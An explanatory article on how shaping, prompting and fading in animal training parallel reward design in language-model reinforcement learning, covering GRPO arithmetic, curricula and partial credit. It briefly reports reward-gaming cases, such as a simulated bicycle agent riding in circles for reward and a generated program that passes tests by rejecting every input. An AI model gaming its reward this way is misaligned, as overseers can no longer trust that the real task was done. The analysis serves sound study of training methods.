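# Teaching behaviors a learner never produces on its own: shaping, prompting and fading in animal training and language model post-training

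## Why can reward not strengthen a behavior that never occurs?

Reward makes a behavior more frequent after the behavior has happened, so a trainer has nothing to reward if the learner never produces it. Shaping, prompting and fading are techniques for teaching a learner something it does not yet do. They come from animal training and from behavior analysis, the branch of psychology that studies how consequences change behavior. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face the same problem and now use closely related techniques in post-training, the phase that turns a general predictor of text into a usable assistant.

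Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, hid sugar solution under the rotating lid of a puzzle box. To reach it, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red tab, which turned the lid. Pushing the blue tab earned nothing by itself. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours, with no trained bee to watch. No bee opened a box, so none received the sugar that could have reinforced the sequence. In one colony, a bee once pushed a blue tab all the way but got no sugar, and no bee in that colony did it again.

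The same thing happens with language models. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one hard mathematics problem and rewarded only a correct final answer. The reward often stayed at zero until the model produced a correct solution by chance, and then the model quickly learned to solve the problem.

Both learners responded to reward, but reward could not strengthen the right behavior until they produced it. The bees readily learned to push the red tab, which did lead to sugar, and a single lucky solution was enough to start the model learning.

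### The trainers' terms

Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent, so sugar reinforces a push only if pushes become more common afterwards. The base rate is how often the learner produces the behavior before any training or help, and it can be very low without being zero. In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016) placed artificial flowers holding sugar solution under a clear table, each with a string that a bee could pull. None of 291 untrained bees got the sugar in a first five-minute test. Of the 110 tested again, two succeeded, and both had moved the string by accident while reaching for the flower.

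The criterion is the standard a response must currently meet to earn reward, and the trainer can change it. In *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, the sheep Fauna and Forrest mostly moved away from the trainer during ten baseline sessions. The experimenters then rewarded the sheep for moving toward the trainer. Fauna met this criterion on 90% of trials, but in two of the three sessions, Forrest neither faced nor approached the trainer on most trials. Later criteria required the sheep to stand within 3 metres of the trainer, or within 1.5.

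A behavior weakens when it no longer earns reward, which behavior analysts call extinction. This limits how long a trainer can wait for a new behavior to appear. The bees at the closed boxes, for example, probed them less as the days went by.

In shaping, a procedure the psychologist B. F. Skinner made famous, the trainer rewards successive approximations to the target behavior, starting with something the learner already does and raising the criterion as it improves. Prompting keeps the target the same and adds temporary help, such as a lure, a touch, a live model or an extra signal, so that the behavior occurs and can earn reward. Fading gradually withdraws this help until the behavior occurs without it. The elephants in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* were new to catching food from a tube. Experimenters pushed a baited stick through the tube, then dropped more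 food while the elephant was taking the bait, and the handlers helped with spoken commands and gestures. The stick was withdrawn first, then the commands and gestures.

Fading can fail and result in prompt dependence, where the behavior appears only while the help is present. Stimulus control is the degree to which a behavior occurs when a signal is present and not when it is absent. For example, if an elephant caught food only when a handler pointed, its catching would be under the control of the pointing.

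In a demonstration, the learner watches another perform the whole behavior. Of 15 bumblebees that foraged beside a trained demonstrator, 5 learned to open the two-step box. The demonstrators themselves had needed temporary help during training. They would not touch the blue tab until Bridges and colleagues put a yellow target and a drop of sugar beneath it. The team then gradually withdrew this help while increasing the reward at the end.

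### How a language model comes to earn rewards

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Pretraining adjusts the parameters on trillions of tokens of existing text so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To write, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Engineers usually call the text it starts from, its input, a prompt, which is unrelated to what animal trainers call prompting.

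Supervised fine-tuning continues the process on example answers that someone else wrote or selected, and makes the model more likely to produce them. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* reports that V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and fine-tuned on about 1.5 million examples.

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model produces its own complete attempts, called rollouts, and is rewarded for the good ones. Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the cycle for tasks with checkable answers. Developers sample several answers to each of many questions, adjust the model's parameters toward the correct ones, and go over the same questions again. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one; in coding, it runs tests. The reward is usually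 1 or 0, but some developers give partial credit, such as the share of tests an answer passes. According to Lambert, this training takes behaviors that work only occasionally in the original model and makes them robust.

Fine-tuning can raise the probability of a correct answer the model would never have written, because a person or another model supplies it. Reinforcement learning trains only on the model's own rollouts.

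### The arithmetic of a group of rollouts

A widely used family of algorithms is group-relative: it scores each rollout against others for the same task. The best known is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. DeepSeek introduced it for a mathematics model, according to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), and saved the cost of a second network that would otherwise have to estimate how well an answer is likely to do. For each task the model produces G rollouts, and each rollout receives an advantage:

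advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the correct rollout has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If four are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one, which fits how quickly the model in *POPE* learned its problem after the first correct solution.

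If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, and if all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean of 1. In both cases the numerator and the standard deviation are zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero. *TRCA* (2026) therefore sets the advantage to zero in these cases, to avoid amplifying numerical noise.

A task produces no update when every rollout fails. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) encountered this state on a path-finding puzzle and call it the zero-reward barrier in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*. Unlike a bee, which might give up, the model keeps the same parameters, so the next group of rollouts is exactly as likely to fail as the last, unless training on other tasks has changed the model in the meantime.

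How often does a group contain both outcomes? If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all G of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. Every other group is mixed, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, give the chance of one as

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

*Prism-GRPO* (2026) divides the group size by this chance to get the average number of rollouts needed for each informative group. The figures below are for groups of eight.

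| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group | Rollouts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.077 | 104 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | about 1,000 |

When p is small, the chance of a mixed group is close to G times p. Doubling the group size then nearly doubles that chance, but the developer still needs roughly 1/p rollouts for each informative group because each group uses twice as many.

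Many developers respond by filtering, so that each update uses only informative groups. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws twelve times as many candidate tasks as a training step needs, generates 16 rollouts for each and keeps only the groups with mixed results. Filtering doesn't help the model learn the hard tasks. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that selection can only move rollouts to tasks that already yield an update.

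Long tasks can easily have success rates as low as those at the bottom of the table. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 15% of the time, independently of the others, and is rewarded only when all ten are right, its chance of a reward is 0.15^10, or about one in 173 million. A million rollouts would have only a 0.6% chance of containing a success.

In the same example, a trainer could use shaping and start by rewarding the first step alone. The model gets that step right in 15% of rollouts, so 73% of groups would be mixed. A trainer could instead use prompting and add a hint to the input, such as a strategy or part of a solution. The hint stays during training and is removed at test. If it supplied the first eight steps, the model would need to get only two right, so its success rate would be 2.25% and about one group in six would be mixed. The example is easier than real tasks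 in one respect, since it assumes that a correct early step is easy to recognize and that a supplied one is easy to build on.

### Impossible, or too rare to see

None of this makes the ten-step task impossible. A language model computes its probabilities with a function, the softmax, that gives every token at least a sliver. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, draw the consequence that every finite text has some probability, although many correct answers are so unlikely that no realistic amount of sampling will find them. (Some sampling settings cut off the least likely tokens, and then certain texts do become impossible.)

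They also trace the barrier to sampling. An idealized update that takes every possible answer into account at once would multiply the probability of each correct answer by the same factor, including one with a one-in-a-billion chance of being produced. Actual training works from samples, so a correct answer that is never sampled contributes nothing to the update.

If a single attempt succeeds with probability s, then n attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. Whether a model seems able to do a task therefore depends on how many attempts it gets. Wu and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a task called "dice". It solved none of the questions within 4 attempts each, 10% of them within 32, and all of them within 8,192. A version of that model trained with long reinforcement learning solved 18% on the first attempt.

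A run of failures limits how high the success rate is likely to be, but doesn't show that it is zero. After n attempts with no success, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Qu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-MATH-17K, a standard training set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. On more than half of the problems, the model never gave a correct answer. Those 32 attempts would have given a training run nothing to reinforce, although the model's success rate on these problems may not be zero.

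Under the bound, any one of those unsolved problems could still have a success rate of up to 9%. The attempts were also limited to about 16,000 tokens, and Qu and colleagues warn that tight limits can make easy problems look hard by cutting solutions short. The share also depends on the model. A stronger model would solve more of the set and would presumably meet the same barrier on harder problems.

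For their main experiments they used a stricter filter, keeping only problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, with twice the length allowed. In a later test, the untrained model solved these problems 0.57% of the time on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without hints or demonstrations, raised that to 13.55%, so waiting for a chance success worked for some of the problems. On about two-thirds of them, the trained model still found no correct answer in 16 attempts.

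## How do trainers build a new behavior from small approximations?

With shaping, a trainer doesn't have to wait for the learner to succeed by chance, but someone has to judge each response as it happens, which nobody did in Skinner's early experiments.

### From automatic feeders to a hand switch

In the work Skinner published in 1938, the apparatus delivered every reward. When a rat pressed a lever, the feeder released a food pellet, and no person judged whether the press was good enough. Peterson (2001), in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, concludes that Skinner had apparently not shaped any behavior by hand before 1943.

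Rosales-Ruiz (2007), in *Teaching Dogs the Clicker Way*, describes other ways Skinner got a first lever press. He let the rats get used to the box and mixed the pellets into their ordinary food so that they would recognize them. Then he released pellets until the rats went to the tray at the sound of the dispenser, and he added the lever only after that. A rat prepared this way often needed only one reward, or at most a few, to start pressing steadily. For more demanding responses, Skinner gradually changed the apparatus and let it reward any response that met the new setting. He called this differentiating a response. He probably had little choice, since only the lever or another part of the apparatus could operate the feeder.

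He was confident that a person could do the job more directly. In a 1937 reply to the researchers Konorski and Miller, he gave the impression that he had already taught rats to press a lever by rewarding approximations himself. Some forty years later, he admitted that he had not, but said he "was sure it could be done".

Skinner finally tried it in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis, where he and his students were working on a wartime project to have pigeons steer weapons. While they waited for government approval, Skinner, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman decided to teach a pigeon to bowl by swatting a small wooden ball down a miniature alley with its beak. *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping*, by the animal trainer Karen Pryor, reports that Skinner detached the feeder's switch and worked it by hand. He gave the pigeon food for looking at the ball, then for touching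 it, then for pecking it harder. Soon the bird was knocking the ball all over the box. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (2022) quotes Skinner's recollection that the result "amazed us". Breland was so impressed that he left academic psychology for "the commercial production of behavior".

The hand switch let Skinner reward progress he could see, such as a glance at a ball, whereas a lever registers only presses.

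In 1951, Skinner explained the method to general readers in *Scientific American*. As far as Peterson can tell, that article was the first to use the word "shaping" in print and the first to describe training with a clicker, a small noisemaker whose sound signals that food is coming. Skinner also promised that a reader could teach a dog a kind of dance step in a single session. He had never done this himself, and Joseph Roddy, a writer for *LOOK* magazine, asked him to prove it.

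### One session, step by step

Roddy brought a young Dalmatian named Agnes and asked Skinner to make her run up a wall. Skinner first set off the photographer's flash and immediately gave Agnes a small cube of beef, repeating this until she learned that the flash signaled food. He also taped horizontal stripes to the wall to judge how high her head went.

To begin shaping, a trainer chooses a response that the animal already makes often and that leads toward the target. Agnes did not run up walls before training, but like any dog she sometimes lifted her head. Rosales-Ruiz advises trainers to look for something the animal already does that they can start rewarding immediately.

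Skinner then rewarded Agnes with the flash and a piece of meat whenever her head rose past the chosen stripe, and the photographer took a picture each time. In his article, Skinner told readers to expect the animal's head to cross the stripe more and more often at this stage.

Next, the trainer moves the line up and withholds reward for lifts that earned it a minute earlier. This works because no animal repeats a movement exactly. Suppose a dog's head usually reaches between 45 and 55 centimetres. A trainer who waits for 80 will have nothing to reward, but lifts above 52 happen regularly. Rewarding only those makes high lifts more common, and the whole range moves up until lifts of 58 are as common as lifts of 52 used to be. The trainer can then require 58.

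Withholding reward may also widen the range. In an earlier experiment that Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010) describe, bar presses varied more in duration when reward was less likely. Trainers rely on the same tendency when they hold back a click for a moment to see whether the animal will try something slightly different. (They can also reward variety itself, which is a separate technique.)

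When a behavior suddenly stops earning rewards, a process called extinction, the animal may respond with a burst of bigger, faster attempts. Some trainers used to provoke these bursts deliberately and reward the most vigorous attempts. In *The 10 Laws of Shaping Revisited*, Chamberland advises against this because extinction frustrates the animal, slows learning and can make the animal aggressive or cause it to quit.

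If the behavior deteriorates, the trainer goes back to an easier criterion. Pryor calls this "going back to kindergarten." The trainer runs quickly through the earlier stages, giving easily earned rewards, and then works up again. This keeps the animal responding, so the trainer still has behavior to reward.

Agnes was jumping up the wall within 20 minutes. Skinner's student Charlie Ferster then used the same flash to train her to step on the pedal of a kitchen wastebasket and open the lid.

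Peterson points out that the demonstration involved some luck. Dalmatians are notorious for jumping up, so Agnes began closer to the target behavior than many dogs would have. The stripes may also have helped. Skinner put them there to guide his own eye, but the photographs suggest that Agnes was jumping at them, which would have made them an accidental prompt. Training one dog for a magazine showed that the procedure can work quickly, but not how much of the speed came from shaping.

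### Pryor's rules, and what supports them

Pryor published ten "laws" of shaping in 1984, and they became a standard guide for trainers. She advised that each increase in the criterion should be small enough that the animal "always has a realistic chance of reinforcement". The trainer should work on one aspect of a behavior at a time and, when introducing a new one, temporarily relax the criteria for the old ones. A dog that has learned to sit for 30 seconds indoors might earn its first rewards outdoors for sitting for two seconds. The trainer should also plan the later stages in advance, in case the animal makes sudden progress, and try a different procedure if the current one isn't working.

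Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues tested step size directly in *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck*. They gave pigeons grain for pecking at particular places in an area ten inches wide, and moved the rewarded place back and forth across it in steps of half an inch to three inches. The birds earned between 25 and 400 rewards before each move. Every step size worked, but larger steps moved the pecking further. Quick changes worked about as well as slow ones, so fairly large steps in rapid succession were the most efficient.

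This counts against the idea that smaller steps are always safer, but it doesn't contradict Pryor's rule as worded, which is about the chance of reward. A pigeon that already pecks all over a panel may have a good chance of hitting a spot three inches away. The experiment provides little evidence about steps that the animal rarely manages.

Another of the original laws was to reward the current level only some of the time before raising the criterion. This was meant to get the animal used to missing a reward, so that a new criterion would be less of a shock. Pryor and Chamberland later dropped this law, and the academy named after Pryor now teaches trainers to reward every response that meets the current criterion. Pryor and Chamberland reason that every learner already misses some rewards because the animal's movements and the trainer's timing vary, and that withholding more at each step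 would slow the process. They based the change on teaching experience and their knowledge of extinction, and cite no trial comparing the two versions.

They also removed the rule against changing trainers partway through, which zoos and shelters often can't follow, and added advice to be ready before the session starts. A trainer who misses a dog's first sniff at a mat, for example, loses the best available starting response. Pryor now prefers to call the list "principles". Apart from step size and the advice to go back, which has some support from simulations, the rules rest mainly on trainers' experience.

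### Letting recent behavior set the criterion

Percentile schedules, which Platt (1973) introduced, let a trainer calculate the chance of reward that a new criterion offers. In ordinary shaping, a stricter criterion also means fewer rewards, and Platt wanted to control the criterion and the frequency of reward separately. In *Shaping in the 21st century*, Galbicka proposes using the method outside the laboratory, where it could give different trainers a common standard that still adapts to each learner.

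The trainer measures every response on a scale, such as the height of a head lift, and keeps the last m measurements. If w is the share of responses that should earn reward, the trainer calculates

k = (m + 1)(1 − w)

and rewards the next response if it beats the k-th of the last m, counting up from the poorest.

The m stored values divide the scale into m + 1 intervals, and if the learner's behavior is steady, the next response is equally likely to fall into any of them. There are m + 1 − k intervals above the k-th value, so the chance of reward is (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1). Setting that equal to w and solving for k gives the formula.

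Suppose m = 9 and the trainer wants to reward 30% of responses, so k = 10 × 0.7 = 7. If the dog's last nine lifts reached 51, 48, 55, 50, 53, 47, 58, 52 and 49 centimetres, the criterion is the seventh value from the bottom, 53. The dog gets food for a lift of 54 but not for one of 52. The 54 then replaces the oldest value, 51, and the criterion rises to 54.

If the dog tires and its next seven lifts all stay below 47 centimetres, the criterion automatically drops below 47 too. The share of rewarded lifts stays near 30% as long as performance is steady, whether the dog is working at 50 centimetres or at 80. The share is higher while the dog is improving and lower while it is getting worse.

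A larger m lets the trainer set the reward rate more finely but keeps old responses that no longer reflect what the learner is doing. With nine stored values, the trainer can set the rate only in steps of 10 percentage points. The formula can also give a fraction for k. In *Response acquisition*, Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers (1993) used m = 12 and w = 0.33, got k = 8.71 and rounded it to 9.

The experimenters used the method on 30 rats. On each trial, a rat pressed a left lever as many times as it liked (a run) and then pressed a right lever once to finish. At first, a third of trials earned food however many presses the rat made, and runs averaged about three presses. The experimenters then set a target of 12 presses. A run now earned food if it was closer to 12 than about two-thirds of the rat's recent runs on the same side of the target. Ties earned food a third of the time, so a rat that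 repeated the same run on every trial would still have received some food.

Average run length rose to just over 10 in about 20 sessions, and 29 of the 30 rats came to make runs near the target. The other rat reached runs of about 12 presses after ten sessions but later drifted back to short runs.

The longer runs earned the rats no extra food. Each trial still had about a one-in-three chance of earning food, and because long runs took more time, most rats earned food at a lower rate than before. Theories that consider only overall rates of reward predict that the runs should have stayed short. Galbicka and colleagues conclude that the rats were responding to a local difference: at any given moment, a run closer to the target than usual was more likely to earn food. A trainer can therefore change behavior a great deal without offering more reward for the harder version.

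Early variation seemed to help. Among rats that got halfway to the target within the first 30 sessions, those with more varied runs beforehand tended to get there sooner, with a correlation of about −0.5. But early variation poorly predicted how soon a rat would settle close to the target. Shaping selects among the responses a learner gives, and one rat gave very little variation to select from, making almost nothing but single presses for about 15 sessions before it began to change.

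Percentile schedules need a scale on which any two responses can be ranked. A program that only marks a language model's final answer right or wrong gives every failed answer the same score.

### When steady steps fail

Many tasks consist of separate steps, and the learner may seldom get the next step right. Tong, Murthy and Reddy (2025), in *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, studied this case with a simulated student that must perform a sequence of actions in order. At level k, the student earns a reward for getting the first k actions right, and any mistake ends the attempt without a reward. A second program, the teacher, receives only the record of successes and failures. After each round of attempts, it raises the level, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

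The student takes the correct action at step i with probability

σ(qᵢ + ε), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The constant ε represents the student's tendency to take the right action before training, and qᵢ starts at zero and changes as the student learns. If the student initially chooses at random among K actions, only one of which is correct, then ε = −log(K − 1).

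The student learns by a temporal-difference rule, which adjusts the value of each action toward the value of what follows it. A reward at the end of a sequence first strengthens the last action, which then raises the value of the action before it, and so on back to the start. Tong and colleagues call this a reinforcement wave.

The same rule can undo the learning. Suppose the student reliably performs five actions and the teacher starts to require six. The student usually fails at the sixth, so the fifth action now rarely leads to a reward and loses value. The fourth then loses value because it leads to the fifth, and the loss spreads back through the sequence. This extinction wave can keep weakening earlier actions after the failures that started it have stopped.

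The simplest teacher raised the level by one whenever the student's recent success rate passed a threshold. When the student had an initial 18% chance of getting each new step right, extinction and recovery alternated, and the student made progress. At 14%, extinction erased the actions the student had already learned, and it stalled. The change was abrupt and came at an initial success rate of about 15% per step. For a student choosing at random, that falls roughly between having six possible actions and having seven.

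A ten-step task with a 15% chance at each step would therefore be at the limit of what this student can learn. The first step is easy enough to reward, but each increase after that could undo earlier learning. The 15% figure depends on this student's learning rule, so there is no reason to expect the same number in a dog or a rat.

To find a better approach, Tong and colleagues gave the teacher a planning algorithm that estimated the student's hidden state from its record and simulated what each possible next move would do. The teacher repeatedly returned to easier levels before moving up again. When the student showed heavy extinction, the teacher quickly cut the difficulty and waited for the student to relearn. This method worked when the initial success rate was about 12% per step, where steady increments failed. At rates around 5%, the planning took too much computation to run.

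They then reduced the planner's behavior to a much simpler adaptive rule. The teacher raises the level when the success rate is high, keeps it the same when the rate is lower but still climbing, and drops back one level when the rate is falling. An automated search set the exact cutoffs.

Laboratories already use "staircase" procedures that lower the difficulty when success drops below a fixed floor. The adaptive rule instead adjusts difficulty based on whether the success rate is rising or falling. A student whose success rate is low but still improving can stay at the current difficulty, while one whose rate has started to fall returns to an easier level before it reaches the floor.

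On the sequence task, the adaptive rule did about as well as the planner wherever the planner could run. When initial success was low, it clearly beat the steady teacher and four existing algorithms that pick whichever level the student is improving on fastest.

The adaptive rule also worked, with no further tuning, on neural networks learning two navigation tasks. One network had to follow a winding, broken odor trail, and the other had to find a hidden source from occasional cues. Both received a reward only at the end. When trained on the hardest trails from the start, the trail-following network never earned a reward in about 1,000 rounds. The adaptive rule outperformed both steady increments and randomly chosen levels. On the trails, it did only modestly better than steady increments, and the main difference was that the steadily trained network forgot more during training.

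Tong and colleagues tested the rule only on simulated learners, so whether it would speed up real animal training is an open question. They point out that experimenters already do something similar by eye. Mice that learn to run through a virtual corridor train for weeks or months, and experimenters often return them to the previous stage when they perform badly. With the adaptive rule, that decision would depend on the record of successes and failures.

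Another version of the teacher could also change the size of its steps. Tiny increases were wasteful because the teacher needed extra attempts to check the student's progress after each one. This agrees with the pigeon experiment, where fairly large steps were efficient. Large steps become harmful when they leave the learner with too few successes to maintain its earlier behavior. A language model in group-relative training avoids one form of this damage, because a group of rollouts that all fail produces no update.

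### Do clickers help?

In every form of shaping, the reward has to strengthen the right response. Food takes time to arrive, and by then the animal may be doing something else, so the response is marked as it happens by a signal the animal has learned to associate with food. For Skinner's rats the signal was the sound of the dispenser, and for Agnes it was the flash. Trainers now usually use a clicker.

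A signal of this kind can greatly speed up learning when food comes late. *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities* cites an experiment in which rats that waited five seconds for food needed a median of 580 trials to learn a discrimination. Rats that received an immediate signal that food was coming learned it in about 20.

Dog trainers, however, usually give the food almost immediately after the click, and controlled tests in dogs have mostly found that the clicker does not speed up training. Smith and Davis (2008) trained pet dogs at home to touch an object with their noses. The clicker did not shorten training, although dogs trained with it kept responding longer after the rewards stopped.

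Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test of shaping itself, in *The click is not the trick*. In the first of three experiments, they taught 90 dogs to sit and stay for longer and longer periods. A third of the dogs received only food, a third heard a spoken marker before the food, and a third heard a click before it. The food-only group reached a significantly higher criterion than the spoken-marker group. From all three experiments together, they concluded that no method was significantly more effective than any other.

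The review *Function matters* reports the same pattern in older work. In one study, 51 dogs learned to open a bread box by pushing up its handle with their muzzles. When they moved to a different box, the dogs that had heard a click learned no faster than those that had received praise and food, or food alone. Four of the five studies in the review found no advantage for the click. The fifth found one, but its trainers also sounded a tone after mistakes, so the tone could have produced the improvement.

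In *What's in a Click?*, Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues (2020) pooled studies of clickers and similar signals, mostly in dogs and horses, and found a more favorable result, with a medium-sized effect.

The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. *Function matters* notes that most of the null results come from simple behaviors with food nearby, where a marker has little delay to bridge. A click may help more when trainers work at a distance or on longer sequences, as they often do. In the miniature pig study that cites the rat experiment, a clicker sped up learning of complex behaviors. The same pigs were worse at discrimination, so there may be a trade-off.

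## Does partial credit shape a language model?

When every rollout fails, a developer can still give the better failures more reward. This partial credit creates the differences in reward that group-relative training learns from, but the model may learn to produce half-right answers and stop improving.

Researchers use "shaping" for procedures that work quite differently. An animal trainer raises the criterion over time, whereas a developer who gives half a point for a half-right answer often keeps the same scoring rule throughout training. In reinforcement learning theory, reward shaping means adding a reward to the one the task already provides. In one version, potential-based shaping, the added reward doesn't change which behavior is best.

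### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a program trained to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Drawing on behavioral psychology, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal.

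Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short path. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each trip back and forth earns 1 point. With no limit on the number of moves, going back and forth eventually earns more than reaching the goal.

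### Extra reward that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance without this problem. The designer gives every state s of the task a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the bicycle is to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back takes the bonus away. If the positions on Klassen's path have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 4. A step forward and back loses 2 points in total, the same as before the designer added the bonuses.

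Over a whole attempt with γ = 1, the extra rewards add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the potential must also be zero in every state where an attempt can end. The bonuses then add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the learner did, so the best behavior stays the best. With a discount, single moves around a loop can still earn a bonus, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the discounted total is still the same however the learner behaves.

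Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary. Any other change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse behavior optimal in some tasks. The guarantee does not cover learning speed, which depends on the potential the designer chooses. According to Klassen, a good potential approximates the most reward the learner could still earn from each state, but the designer usually doesn't know that in advance.

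With potential-based shaping, standard GRPO would still make no update when every rollout in a group fails. GRPO scores a rollout by its total reward, and all the rollouts in a group start from the same task. Shaping would therefore add the same −Φ(s₀) to every total, and GRPO would remove it when it subtracts the group's mean. An extra reward can get past the zero-reward barrier only if it gives some failed rollouts a higher total than others, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

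Partial credit for a finished answer is still safer than the bicycle's reward. The model receives it only once per answer, so it can't collect more by repeating steps, and a complete answer earns the most. The main danger is that the model stops improving before it produces complete answers. But an agent that earns reward for each action could keep repeating rewarded actions, as the bicycle did by riding in circles.

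### A sudden jump after 450 steps

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used partial credit only in the first stage of training. They turned an old computer game, Manufactoria, into a small programming language that no model could have seen before. Each program describes a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the colored tape they carry. In the main experiment, the factory had to accept robots whose tape contained a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

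Researchers trained a language model on 742 puzzles with GRPO. When only programs that passed every test earned reward, the model made no progress. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the score rose at first but leveled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Some tests are easy to pass for the wrong reason. For example, a factory program that rejects every robot passes every test where rejection is correct.

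Sun and colleagues then switched the model trained on partial credit to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. Then the success rate jumped, and the model learned to solve nearly all the puzzles.

The first stage seems to have made complete solutions just common enough to sample. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 768 programs. Even if only one program in 10,000 were a complete solution, one would appear about every 13 steps. GRPO reinforces such rare successes strongly.

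An animal would probably quit during such a long wait. The model kept what it had learned, so the wait cost only computing time.

Sun and colleagues shortened the wait by adding up to three earlier successful programs to a puzzle's group of rollouts, although the model then took longer to reach its final level. They saw similar late jumps with other models and tasks. But on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial credit rose slightly and leveled off, and no program passed all the tests.

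### When half-right answers get in the way

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why partial credit can stall. They analyzed a simplified model that chooses among a fixed set of answers. Each answer y has a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the answers have nothing in common, training changes each score at the rate

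π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the average reward. A common answer can therefore gain on a better one that the model rarely produces.

Suppose the model gives a correct answer 0.1% of the time and earns 1 point for it, gives a half-right answer 20% of the time and earns 0.5 points, and otherwise earns nothing. The average reward is 0.101. The correct answer's score grows at a rate of 0.001 × 0.899, or about 0.0009, while the half-right answer's score grows at 0.2 × 0.399, or about 0.08, which is almost 90 times as fast. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, this makes the correct answer even rarer.

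Eventually almost every answer is half right, and the model hardly ever samples a correct one. The average reward is then close to 0.5, so a half-right answer earns about the average. In group-relative training, a group of rollouts that all earn 0.5 produces no more of an update than a group that all earn 0. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay in learning the correct answer can be arbitrarily long if that answer is rare enough at the start. Giving the half-right answer the lowest reward avoids this delay.

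They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B by adding two requirements to ordinary requests, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and the other gave 1 only if the response met both. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two requirements were about equally likely to be met at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

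There were exceptions. In some cases where the model was initially much more likely to meet one requirement than the other, it quickly learned both requirements with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward. Starting probabilities alone are therefore not enough to choose between the rewards.

The theory suggests that similarity between answers matters too. If half-right and correct answers share features, strengthening one also strengthens the other, and the half-right answer need not keep the model from learning the correct one. If their features conflict, the model may never reach the correct answer. An incomplete proof that uses the right method may be a useful step toward a full proof, but rewarding a factory that rejects every robot probably teaches the model little about recognizing a color sequence.

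These results fit the Manufactoria experiment, where partial credit stalled by itself but left the model able to find complete solutions.

### Grading against a rubric

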